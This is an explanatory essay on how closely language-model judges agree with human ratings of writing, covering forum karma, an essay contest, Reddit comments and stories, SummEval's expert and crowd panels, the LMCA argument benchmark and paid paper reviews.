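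Botas concludes that the scores track real quality to some extent, and that a higher correlation probably indicates a better grader. The models might have seen the posts' karma during training, but the correlations were stable before and after the training cutoff. Botas also accepts that a post's text can reveal its author, and that knowing the author helps to predict karma but gives no information about the argument.

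A stronger model may therefore agree more with karma because it judges arguments better, or because it knows more about the forum and its well-known authors. The project's scores for author fame correlated slightly more with the quality scores than with scores for things like eye-catching titles, which Botas calls perhaps reassuring. The best-known authors may write the best posts, but a model that scored posts higher because their authors were famous would produce the same pattern, so these correlations don't show why a stronger model agrees more with karma.

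In the comments, a reader objected that chatbots aren't very good at judging reasoning, and that the scores might instead measure the tone or complexity of the language, which would also correlate with karma. The reader suggested asking plainer questions, such as how rigorous or well structured a post is. Another commenter pointed out that the model had given a particularly high quality score to a news update with job listings.

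Botas agreed that the scores partly measure things that models wrongly score as quality, and thought the scores were probably worse than karma. But even a crude measure is useful where there are no votes, for example before an author publishes a draft. Botas also argued that the scores depend on what the model is asked to rate. Scores for quality and for controversy both correlated with karma and with the number of comments, but quality correlated more with karma and controversy more with comments.

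This shows that the model wasn't just giving one overall rating under two names. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a model that treated a calm tone and complex sentences as quality would also give heated posts low marks for quality and high marks for controversy.

A better test would measure tone, complexity and length separately, then check whether the quality scores still predict karma among posts that are alike in these respects. Suppose the quality scores correlate at 0.4 with karma and 0.6 with length, and karma correlates at 0.5 with length. The correlation between quality scores and karma, after adjusting for length, is:

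(0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5) ÷ √[(1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.5²)] = 0.14

Most of the original correlation would then come from length. If the quality scores correlated at only 0.1 with length, the adjusted figure would still be 0.41. Botas's results are compatible with either case.

### Quality scores and contest results

The pseudonymous blogger philosophybear tested language models as judges in *I've Solved Content Discovery!* (2026), using entries to a review contest run by Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Contestants could review anything except books, and the blog's readers had scored the entries.

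The judges were two of Anthropic's models, the small, cheap Claude Haiku and the larger Claude Opus. Each essay was paired with ten different rivals and shown first in five of the pairings. The model scored both essays from 0 to 10, where 5 meant a typical, competent entry, and each essay's result was its average score over the ten pairings. In an earlier version, the model only picked the better essay, but this discarded too much information, and the model too often favoured whichever essay came first. Scoring essays one at a time would have left the model without a standard of comparison. The prompt described a writing contest but didn't mention the blog or its readers, so the model's task was to judge quality.

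The sample contained 57 essays of under 8,000 words: five finalists, two honourable mentions, 30 others from the top 50, and 20 chosen at random from the rest. The exact order was known only for the 30. For the others, the calculation used a range of possible ranks, such as 1 to 5 for the finalists.

The average of the two models' ranks had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ranking. Four of the five finalists were in the models' top five. The chance of a random ranking placing at least four there is about 1 in 16,000. The models ranked the fifth finalist, an essay on early-stage clinical trials, 19th. The blog has many readers interested in medicine, and philosophybear suggests that they liked the essay more than a general reader would.

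With 57 essays, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.76 runs from about 0.62 to 0.85, or slightly wider because some of the ranks are uncertain. This is clearly better than guessing, but the true correlation could be a good deal lower or higher.

Correcting for noise in the readers' scores, philosophybear raises the figure to 0.80. The correction assumes that about 32 readers scored each essay and that reliability is 0.5, a figure taken from studies of similar reviewing. If 0.5 is the reliability of a single reader, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a smaller correction:

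reliability of the average = 32 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 31 × 0.5) = 0.97

corrected correlation = 0.76 ÷ √0.97 = 0.77

The corrected correlation would reach 0.80 if a single reader's reliability were about 0.22. That isn't implausible, and philosophybear suspects that 0.5 is too high. If 0.5 was the reliability of the average of three or four reviewers' scores, a single reviewer's reliability would be 0.20 to 0.25. Either way, the correction is small compared with the uncertainty from the sample. Random noise in the readers' scores also explains little of the gap between 0.76 and 1, so most of the gap must come from differences in what the models and readers valued, or from noise in the models' own scores.

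None of the contest's winners were in the sample, because they were too long or their authors had withdrawn them. Leaving out the best entries usually lowers a correlation, since the remaining essays are more alike, so this probably didn't inflate the result. But the test can't show whether the models would recognise the best essays, which is what someone searching for unknown talent would most want to know. The sample also included most of the eligible essays from the top 50 but only some of the rest, so the correlation across the whole contest might differ.

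The blogger had to repeat part of the experiment because some of the essay files were faulty. When asked to defend its low score for one review, Opus opened the file and found four essays joined together. A search of the other files brought the number of faulty ones to 14, five of which were only cut short. The 14 included all the essays on which the models and readers had disagreed most. With them removed, 43 essays remained and the correlation was much higher. philosophybear then reran the faulty essays with the correct text, added two that the first search had missed, and dropped two more that turned out to be faulty.

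Correcting the files was clearly right, and the search covered all of them instead of only the outliers. But the blogger also made other decisions after the first results. The blogger added Opus after seeing that Haiku did well, then averaged the two, which greatly increased the correlation. When researchers make several such choices without a plan, the final figure tends to be somewhat inflated.

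The essays or the contest results might also have been in the models' training data. The blogger philosophybear considers this unlikely, because automated tools couldn't access the essays and a version of Opus that explained its reasoning never mentioned the results. However, training data can influence a model's judgements without appearing in its stated reasoning. The blogger proposes a cleaner test, in which the models score the entries in a contest before the readers' scores come out.

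### What models and readers both reward

The contest gives some evidence on whether models and readers agree because both reward tone and complexity. philosophybear measured sentence length, readability and variety of vocabulary, and found that almost none of these were related to the readers' ranks, the models' ranks or the difference between the two.

With only 57 essays, a correlation has to be above about 0.26 to be statistically significant, so a weak relationship could easily go undetected. A single feature could account for the whole 0.76 correlation between the two rankings only if it correlated strongly with both, for example at 0.87 with each. The sample is large enough to reveal a relationship that strong, so simple measures of complexity probably don't explain the result. A combination of several features still could, and so could a quality that is harder to measure, such as a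 confident tone. Style may also matter more on a forum, where the writing varies more than in a contest.

In the contest, the larger model, Opus, agreed with the readers slightly less than Haiku did, which doesn't support the idea that a larger model always agrees more with people. By Botas's reasoning, Haiku would probably be the better grader, but the cause of the difference makes this doubtful.

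Opus ranked essays that broke the conventions of a review higher than Haiku did. Claude Sonnet, a third model, rated each essay for unconventional form and strangeness of premise, and the difference between the Opus and Haiku ranks correlated at 0.45 with the first rating and 0.55 with the second. Readers were closer to Haiku on unconventional form but moderately closer to Opus on strange premises. The blogger philosophybear thinks the most likely explanation is that Opus understands playful writing better, but admits to having a stake in the question, because Opus placed the blogger's own entry, one of the 57, in the top third and Haiku placed it near the bottom quarter.

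Opus's lower agreement with readers partly reflects better judgement if it understands these essays better, but if it just likes novelty, the readers may be right. The votes can't show which explanation is correct because they are one side of the disagreement. philosophybear suggests comparing both Opus and the votes with a group of 10 to 20 people whose collective judgement the blog's readers would trust more than their own.

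### Predicting votes

In a further test, philosophybear asked Opus to predict how each entry would do with the blog's readers, and to write a short assessment of its likely reception before scoring it. The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the readers' ranking, higher than for Opus's quality judgements, though the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.1). Even if the difference is real, Opus may have done better either because it was predicting votes or because it reasoned in writing first, which the quality prompt hadn't asked it to do.

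Opus's predictions also showed a bias that the quality judgements didn't. They correlated at about 0.35 with how stereotypically masculine an essay was, although masculinity was unrelated to the actual results. Opus seems to have relied on a stereotype of the blog's readers, yet its predictions were good overall.

According to philosophybear, these predictions are about as good a guide to what a very large number of readers would think as the average score from eight randomly chosen readers. The figure of eight depends heavily on how reliable each reader is. If each reader's reliability is 0.5, the predictions are only as good as the average of about two readers, and if it is 0.22, they are as good as the average of about ten.

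Models have done much worse at predicting votes on short Reddit comments. In *VASTU*, by Goyal and colleagues, the best prompted model reached an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the best system trained on votes. Models given plain prompts missed over 80% of the comments that communities had valued. Both the models and the comments, which date from May 2016 to February 2017, are now old.

The wording of the question may explain some of these misses. The plain prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% of its community by upvotes, but half the comments in the test met that standard. A model that took the question literally would rarely answer yes, so it would miss most of the valued comments even if it could rank comments well. The prompted models also gave only yes/no answers, while the best trained systems gave probabilities, which reveal more about how they rank the comments.

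To see how much this could matter, imagine a judge that ranks comments as well as the best trained system but has to answer yes or no. Suppose it is strict enough to accept only 5% of the ordinary comments. If its impressions of the valued and ordinary comments follow bell curves of equal width, it will accept about 23% of the valued ones and miss the other 77%. For yes/no answers, AUROC is the average of the share of valued comments the judge accepts and the share of ordinary comments it rejects:

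AUROC = (0.23 + 0.95) ÷ 2 = 0.59

This imaginary judge would do about as badly as the prompted models, despite ranking comments much better than its score suggests.

The models were probably also worse than the trained system at recognising what communities liked, since strictness can't fully explain their scores. Prompts that asked them to reason step by step or consider a standard list of human values reduced misses by nearly 30 percentage points, but the models' AUROC was still no more than 0.60. The imaginary judge's AUROC would rise to 0.66 if it became lenient enough to miss only half the valued comments.

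The researchers also read 150 comments that GPT-4o had misclassified. It often rejected short or casually profane comments as low effort or unprofessional. In expert communities such as AskHistorians, it sometimes made the opposite error, which is better evidence of how well it judges quality. It accepted comments that sounded authoritative but were factually wrong or missed important nuance. In those cases, the votes were probably a better measure of quality.

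### Stories with more upvotes

Results for short stories on Reddit have been closer to those for the essay contest. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used stories from WritingPrompts, a community where people post an idea and others reply with stories. The model judge had to choose between two stories written for the same idea. The test contained 2,480 pairs posted since January 2023, and the stories averaged 550 words.

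The researchers took several steps to make the votes a fairer reference. Both stories in a pair needed at least ten upvotes, and the difference in votes had to be at least 25%. The more popular story also had to be the later one, so its lead couldn't be due to more time on the site. The more popular story was still longer in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one.

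Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the more popular story in 73% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 70% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 58%. The best models trained on other pairs from the same community reached 78%.

A small model levelled off at 65% when trained on story pairs that the researchers hadn't adjusted for posting time or length. Adjusting for time alone raised this to 70%, but the model still chose the longer story in most cases. Neither adjustment accounts for an author's fame or a story's position on the page, so the remaining votes may still reflect more than the writing.

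It's unclear whether Claude's 73% measures quality judgement or vote prediction. Fein and colleagues wrote six prompts, some asking which story was better and others asking which would get more upvotes. For each family of models, they kept the prompt that produced the most agreement with the votes on 500 training pairs. This is a sensible way to predict votes, but it means they would have rejected a prompt that made a model a better critic if Reddit's voters disagreed with the model's verdicts.

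Later research still uses these votes to assess writing. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests model judges on the same 2,480 comparisons, showing each pair in both orders. *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a prompt for comparing stories by which one would get more upvotes from Reddit users. A judge that does this well can predict what these voters like, which may differ from what a literary critic would call creative.

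Agreement with votes on human-written stories also carried over poorly to machine-written ones. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 ideas, then used one of their trained models to pick the best and worst for each idea. 46 crowdworkers compared the two, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. They preferred the story picked as best 57% of the time and the one picked as worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

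The researchers see this as confirmation that their trained models can judge new stories. But 57% is a small advantage when the choice is between the supposed best and worst of 64. The stories may have been too similar to tell apart reliably, or the crowdworkers' tastes may have differed from those of Reddit's voters. Either way, a judge's agreement with votes on human writing is a poor guide to how well it can rank a chatbot's stories.

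### The comments that Reddit's AI answers select

Reddit Answers is a search feature that uses AI to write answers from Reddit comments. For *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) asked it 10,000 questions from 20 advice and support communities, three times each. The system's selection of comments from a discussion reveals a preference, although nobody asked it to judge quality.

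The typical comment selected by Reddit Answers had a higher score than 91% of the comments in the same discussion, while the typical unselected comment had a higher score than 45%. This is much closer agreement with votes than in the test of short comments, but the comparison isn't fair because Reddit Answers may use the votes or the order in which the site displays comments. The researchers couldn't see how it makes its choices.

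The selected comments also had advantages unrelated to their content. Of these, 92% replied directly to the original post, compared with 53% of all comments. They appeared a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. Since early, prominent comments tend to collect more votes anyway, the system's agreement with voters is weak evidence that it can recognise a good comment.

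Among comments in the same discussion, the system and the voters both favoured formal language and were less favourable to personal experience and positive emotion. Voters slightly favoured toxic comments, but the system was less likely to select them than other comments of similar score, age and position.

Votes only partly explained the system's preference for formal writing. Comments one standard deviation more formal had 49% higher odds of being selected, or 21% higher after adjusting for score, age and position. Formal comments may also have answered the question more directly, so this doesn't prove that the system selected them for their formality. Personal accounts can be valuable evidence in a discussion of illness or family life, and a system that leaves them out may agree with many voters while giving a less useful answer.

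### Why the results differ so much

Some of the apparent difference comes from the choice of measure. If scores are bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.76 means that both rankings put about 78% of pairs in the same order. This conversion puts the contest result on roughly the same scale as the results for stories and the AUROC for comments.

| Texts | What the model had to judge | Human reference | Pairs in the right order |
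|---|---|---|---|
| Contest essays | Quality | Readers' average scores | About 78% |
| Contest essays | Likely success with readers | Readers' average scores | About 81% |
| Reddit stories | Quality or upvotes, depending on the prompt | Which of two stories had more upvotes | 58% to 73% |
| Reddit comments | Whether a comment was in the top 5% | Top 5% or bottom 70% by score | 53% to 62% |

The contest result and the best result for stories are closer than "0.76" and "73%" make them appear, while agreement on comments is much lower. The tests on stories and comments should also have been easier in one respect, because the researchers left out pairs of stories with similar votes and comments with middling scores, whereas the contest included essays with neighbouring ranks.

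The length of the texts probably affects how closely judgements agree with votes. In an essay, a judge can see whether the author develops an idea, anticipates objections and keeps the reader's interest. A comment may contain only a sentence or two, so there is less to judge, and its success may depend on a single joke.

Comments also depend more on context than essays do. An essay usually explains its own subject, so a model given only the text has most of the information a reader had. In *VASTU*, giving GPT-4o the comment being answered and a description of the community raised its AUROC from 0.58 to 0.62. The same information raised the AUROC of Gemma 3 4B, a small model trained on the votes, from 0.65 to 0.71. The input still left out how early a comment had appeared and where it stood in the discussion.

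The contest also averaged the scores readers gave each essay, so attracting more readers didn't automatically raise an essay's result. Karma and Reddit scores are totals, which usually grow with the number of readers. Contest entrants sometimes get friends to vote for them, but contest scores are still closer to ratings than most votes are.

How researchers choose the items also affects the result. A sample of every fourth post on the Effective Altruism Forum includes announcements and job listings as well as arguments, and it's hard to say what "epistemic quality" means for a job listing. A model might rank the arguments well but agree poorly with karma because readers vote differently on announcements. Differences between types of post could also produce most of the agreement, even if the model ranks the arguments poorly. The contest avoided much of this problem because all the entries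 were reviews.

The effect of asking a model to predict votes instead of judging quality probably depends on the community. Astral Codex Ten readers seem to reward much of what a model rates as good writing, so the two questions gave similar results. In a gaming community that rewards in-jokes, a model could judge a comment's quality correctly and still mispredict its votes.

Finally, the contest used two newer models and averaged 20 scores for each essay, ten from each, while the test on Reddit comments used one answer per comment. Averaging reduces random variation in each model's scores and can cancel out some of the differences between models. No study has changed these conditions one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. A simple start would be to give the old Reddit comments to a current model, show it the surrounding discussion, and ask for a score from 0 to 100 instead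 of a yes or no.

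## How the choice of human raters changes the result

A model judge can look good or useless depending on whose ratings researchers compare it with. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) provides a clear example. It collected summaries of 100 news articles from each of 16 computer systems, 1,600 in all. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks online) scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance.

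### Two panels, one set of summaries

One article was about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover, and a summary of it wrongly stated that the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave this summary an average of 2.0 for consistency, and the crowdworkers gave it 3.4. Another summary contained the words "camera camera camera". The experts gave it an average of 1.7 for fluency, and the crowdworkers gave it 2.8. A third had no obvious mistakes. The experts gave it 5.0 on every criterion, but the crowdworkers gave it between 3.4 and 3.8, about the same as they gave the summary with the manhole error.

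Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation between the two panels' average scores. To test what this means for a model judge, Narayanan had Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from 2024, score the same summaries.

| Criterion | Judge with experts | Judge with crowdworkers | Experts with crowdworkers | One crowdworker with the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
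| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

A researcher would have considered this judge fairly good based on the expert ratings alone, but would have rejected it based on the crowd ratings alone.

The crowdworkers agreed with one another, so they weren't answering at random. The judge's weakness doesn't explain the gap either, since the experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. Narayanan also tried six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, though not steadily, while the correlation with the crowd stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

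Fabbri and colleagues had noticed that crowdworkers tended to give a summary similar scores on all four criteria. The crowd's overall scores correlated at only 0.07 with the experts', which suggests that the crowdworkers were not simply rating overall quality. Their scores also had almost no relation to the length of the summaries.

### What the crowdworkers' scores varied with

Narayanan then measured how much of the variation in each panel's scores depended on which system had written the summary. Suppose system A's two summaries score 5 and 4, and system B's score 2 and 1. The averages are 4.5 and 1.5, and knowing which system wrote a summary explains 90% of the variation in the scores. If A's summaries scored 5 and 1 and B's scored 4 and 2, both systems would average 3, and knowing the system would explain none of the variation. The same calculation can measure how much of the variation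 depends on the article, since some articles may be easier to summarise or more pleasant to read about.

| Scores from | Variation explained by the system | Variation explained by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 18% to 34% | 5% to 23% |
| Crowdworkers | about 1% | 11% to 16% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32% to 45% | 13% to 18% |
| Chance alone | about 1% | about 6% |

People usually use SummEval to learn which systems write better summaries, and the crowd's ratings contain no detectable information about that. For that purpose, the judge's disagreement with the crowd is evidence against the crowd's ratings. Narayanan cautions that this doesn't show the crowdworkers did poor work. Fabbri and colleagues had screened the workers and paid them an average of $12 an hour, and the workers' ratings were consistent.

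It's unclear what the crowdworkers were agreeing about. Narayanan describes their ratings as varying mainly by article, but the article explains only 5 to 10 percentage points more than chance would. Most of their agreement must therefore concern individual summaries, in ways neither the experts nor the judge could predict. They may have responded to something nobody measured. A clerical error could also produce this pattern. If each article's crowd ratings had been attached to the wrong summaries, the workers would still agree with one another and their ratings would still vary by article, but the ratings would lose nearly all connection with the experts and the systems. There is no direct evidence of such a mix-up, but Narayanan's checks of the data covered the number of ratings and how closely each panel's raters agreed, and neither would reveal one.

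The study also covers only one dataset, one prompt and one family of older models. Only the experts had a second round in which they could see each other's scores, so the gap between the panels could come from the experts' knowledge, from the extra round, or from both. Narayanan looked for other datasets on which to repeat the test. Of 13 collections, only SummEval had separate ratings from two panels in enough detail, so nobody knows how often two panels differ this much.

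*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021), an earlier study of machine translation, found a milder version of the same split. Professional translators marked the individual errors in translations from Chinese to English and English to German. Crowdworkers' scores for the same systems correlated weakly with the translators' scores and ranked the systems quite differently. Scores from many automatic programs already matched the translators' scores better than the crowdworkers' scores did.

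The translators' error marking also showed a large gap in quality between human and machine translations. The crowd's scores didn't show it, and neither did scores from professional translators who used a simpler method. The translators' expertise therefore revealed the gap only when they looked for specific errors.

### A benchmark of rated arguments

Forum posts often argue about questions that have no agreed answer. The closest test of model judges on such material is LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), the set of rated arguments by Cooper and colleagues. Each item pairs a short text defending a position with a critique of it, on topics including ethics, decision theory, politics and the risks of AI. The researchers rate critiques because they think people who disagree about a conclusion, such as whether utilitarianism is true, can still agree on whether a particular objection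 to it is good.

Raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique states is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out exactly what it means |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
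| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection |
| Overall | How good it is, starting from centrality × strength |

A critique can be entirely correct and still get a low overall score, for example because it attacks a minor detail.

One position in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
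3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The first critique, that premise 1 already contains an "ought", is mistaken because premise 1 only describes what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if nobody had any moral duties. Three raters gave this critique 1 for centrality, between 0 and 0.1 for strength, and between 0 and 0.05 overall. A second critique is that premise 2 implies a moral claim, because if everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave the second critique between 0.95 and 1 overall. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, one of its largest errors in the dataset.

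Raters can agree on the overall score even when they disagree about its parts. For a critique of approval voting, one rater gave 0.34 for centrality and 0.94 for strength, while another gave 0.50 and 0.55. They disagreed about which claim the critique attacked, but their overall scores were 0.35 and 0.27. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product of centrality and strength when they compare raters.

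### Seven to eight hours of discussion

To measure how much experts agree, Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques at random. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing each other's scores. The raters then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and further in writing. Their instructions were to change a score only in response to an argument, not just because others disagreed.

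The researchers measured disagreement as an average difference on the 0 to 1 scale. They gave half the weight to the overall score and, for most critiques, spread the other half over the remaining scores. The table compares each set of ratings with the average of the raters' final ratings.

| Ratings | Average difference from the final average |
|---|---|
| Each person's first ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
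| Each person's ratings after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

GPT-5, the best model at the time, was further from the final average than any of the people was before the discussion. But this comparison favours the people, because each of them helped determine the final average and could argue for their own view in the meetings.

A fairer comparison uses first ratings, which people gave independently. Emery Cooper, the main rater, and Caspar Oesterheld rated 209 of the same critiques. His ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed from hers by 0.208. Two other raters differed from her by 0.159 and 0.151, compared with 0.204 and 0.211 for GPT-5 on the same critiques. GPT-5's disagreement with Cooper was therefore 28% to 50% larger than another expert's, which is a clear gap but smaller than the table suggests.

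Most large disagreements came from different readings of a text, or from different views on how much detail a critique needs. After discussion, the raters' scores were within 0.3 of each other on the vast majority of the critiques that had divided them. Three large disagreements remained, even though the raters were careful experts with a detailed rubric. One was over a critique of the position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique's objection was that it would be strange to call people unfree to walk if their government had removed their legs at birth, but not if they had been born without legs. Overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing the raters found the example.

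### LMCA's current size and scores

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings by August 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, explains that a model's score is now the Pearson correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. The benchmark's creators estimate from the agreement between raters that a perfect judge would score about 85.

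LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The rest comes from a test of whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent, and a test of decision theory, each worth 20%. On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest index score, 73.6, compared with an estimated ceiling of 91. This implies a score of at least 56 on LMCA, because perfect results on the other two tests would contribute only 40 points:

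(73.6 − 40) ÷ 0.6 = 56

The best LMCA scores were still well below 85. Scores on the whole index had been rising roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected models to start reaching LMCA's ceiling in about a year.

### One main rater, with models checking her work

Emery Cooper has rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The other raters have contributed about 700 ratings, so more than half of the critiques must have ratings only from her. A model that shares her particular judgements will therefore score higher than an equally good one that doesn't. The independent ratings show that her judgements are far from arbitrary, but most of the people who gave them work with her at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Philosophers from elsewhere might agree with this group less than its members agree with each other. In that case, 0.85 would be the ceiling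 for matching this group, and the ceiling for experts in general would be lower. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results.

A judge could also do quite well just by recognising the researchers' writing style. In 2025, models had written about half of the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers had written were almost always strong. Raters didn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess.

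Emery Cooper rechecked her ratings in the cases where she disagreed most with the best model judges, and some of her corrections moved her ratings towards theirs. She was less likely to recheck mistakes that the models shared. This selection can raise the models' scores even if every correction is right. Suppose she makes ten mistakes, and the models make the same mistake in five of those cases. Checking only the disagreements could fix the other five, leaving only errors on which the models agree with her.

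Rechecking seems to have improved the ratings. On the 52 test critiques, one rater reviewed most of her scores before the discussion, and the average gap between her scores and the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She had the models' judgements at hand but thought that most of the benefit came from looking again. Some of the improvement may reflect her own influence on the final average. Reviewing only the disagreements can bias the ratings, and reviewing a random sample as well would reduce that bias. Because the dataset keeps the original ratings, researchers can test whether a model's score depends on the revisions.

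For judging arguments, LMCA is still a better reference than karma. Its raters read every critique and followed a written standard, without knowing how popular the critiques were. But the standard comes from a small group, so a good score is stronger evidence when the model also agrees with the raters other than Emery Cooper.

### GPT-5 Pro and paid reviewers

*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 Pro with a wider range of experts, who reviewed working papers in economics and social science for The Unjournal, an organisation that pays researchers for such reviews and publishes them. The model was given 45 of these papers and the same guidelines as the experts. It had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before scoring, and to ignore the authors' names and institutions. Like the experts, it scored each paper from 0 to 100 relative to other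 recent research in the same area.

Most papers had two reviewers. For overall quality, the rank correlation was 0.43 between pairs of experts and 0.52 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. When the researchers adjusted the second figure to estimate how well the model would agree with a single expert, it fell to 0.44, almost the same as the correlation between two experts.

The next table gives results for each criterion, without that adjustment. The last column is a rough ceiling for agreement with the experts' average, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula for 1.9 reviewers per paper.

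| Criterion | Two experts | GPT-5 Pro with the experts' average | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | none |

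GPT-5 Pro came closest to the ceiling on global relevance, where the experts agreed least and the ceiling is most uncertain. With so few papers, the true correlation between experts on this criterion could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4. On claims and evidence, where the experts agreed more, the model reached only about half the ceiling.

The main result also depends on the choice of measure. The Pearson correlation for overall quality was 0.57 between experts but 0.34 between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average. The model gave less extreme scores than people did, so its scores differed most from theirs for the best and worst papers. Those papers affect the Pearson correlation more than the rank correlation. GPT-5 Pro may therefore rank most papers about as well as another reviewer would, but still score the worst ones too high.

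GPT-5 Pro scored papers 6.4 points higher than the experts did on average, but 17 points lower for open science. Klotzbücher and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 Pro to match the models' written criticisms with the experts'. On some papers, the models found nearly all of the experts' main concerns, but on others they missed important ones. The papers and their published reviews may have been in the training data, and GPT-5 Pro scored each paper only once. The researchers conclude that such a model could be a useful extra reviewer but shouldn't replace peer review.

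Experts also disagreed often in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026). Fifty people with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, five people per pair. GPT-5.5 matched 68% of their individual verdicts, while two people judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. The 58% figure implies that a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched between 72% and 78% of the verdicts, so GPT-5.5 did fairly well at following the consensus. But the majority was probably three against two or four against one on most pairs, so there was little consensus to follow. With only ten pairs, the 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 54% to 80%.

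### Human rights cases

In a study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, three model judges agreed with each other more than with people. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom of expression cases, in which the court considers whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law allowed the interference, whether its aim was legitimate and whether it was necessary. Three senior law students, who could see the court's own reasoning, rated how fully GPT-5.4 had covered each step in 22 cases. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 also gave ratings under the same instructions.

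The models agreed with each other more than the students did on these ratings (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for the models and 0.09 for the students). The models' scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the model judges are reliable but aren't a valid substitute for people.

The evidence for the second part is weak because the students' ratings are a poor reference. Their scores were mostly 4 or 5, and 87% were within one point of each other, so there was little variation to match. If we treat their alpha of 0.09 as the reliability of a single student, the average of the three has a reliability of about 0.23, which limits any correlation with it to about 0.48. GPT-5.5's correlation of 0.33 is more than two thirds of that maximum. The calculation is rough, since alpha also counts differences in strictness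 as disagreement, but it shows that noise in the students' scores could explain much of the gap.

The models may have agreed with each other because they shared a bias, or because they detected real differences that the students' scores didn't reflect. Ratings of a few of the analyses by independent human rights lawyers would help to distinguish these explanations. The models differed little on whether GPT-5.4 had covered each step at all, but they disagreed about how concise its analyses were. Their alpha for conciseness was 0.08, slightly lower than the students' 0.11, because DeepSeek scored leniently and Claude strictly.

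Despite their weak agreement on individual cases, the models and students ranked the three prompts used with GPT-5.4 in the same order. Both groups put the prompt written by a legal expert first, the one based on the court's official guide second and the plain one third. On the main practical question, which prompt to use, a researcher would have reached the same answer with either group.

### Whose ratings to use

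The right panel depends on what people will use the judge for.

| What the judge is for | Whose ratings to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising sound arguments | Several experts with a written rubric | High cost, and opinions that a small group shares |
| Finding faults that instructions can describe | Trained crowdworkers | They may miss faults that need specialist knowledge |
| Telling whether readers will find a post clear or useful | Ordinary readers, on request | They may not check whether the post is right |
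| Predicting how a post will do on a forum | Votes | They also depend on visibility, timing and the author's name |

Experts are expensive mainly because careful judgement takes time. Cooper and colleagues' raters needed about 5 to 15 minutes for a short critique. At that rate, LMCA's 2,140 ratings would take between 180 and 535 hours, and a long forum post takes much longer to assess. The Unjournal results show that one expert isn't enough, since two paid reviewers of the same paper often disagree. It's usually better to have three experts rate 50 posts than one rate 150, unless the aim is only to find out what that person thinks.

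Experts also need to know about the subject of the post. A philosopher may be good at finding a gap in an ethical argument but not know whether the cost figures in a post about malaria are plausible.

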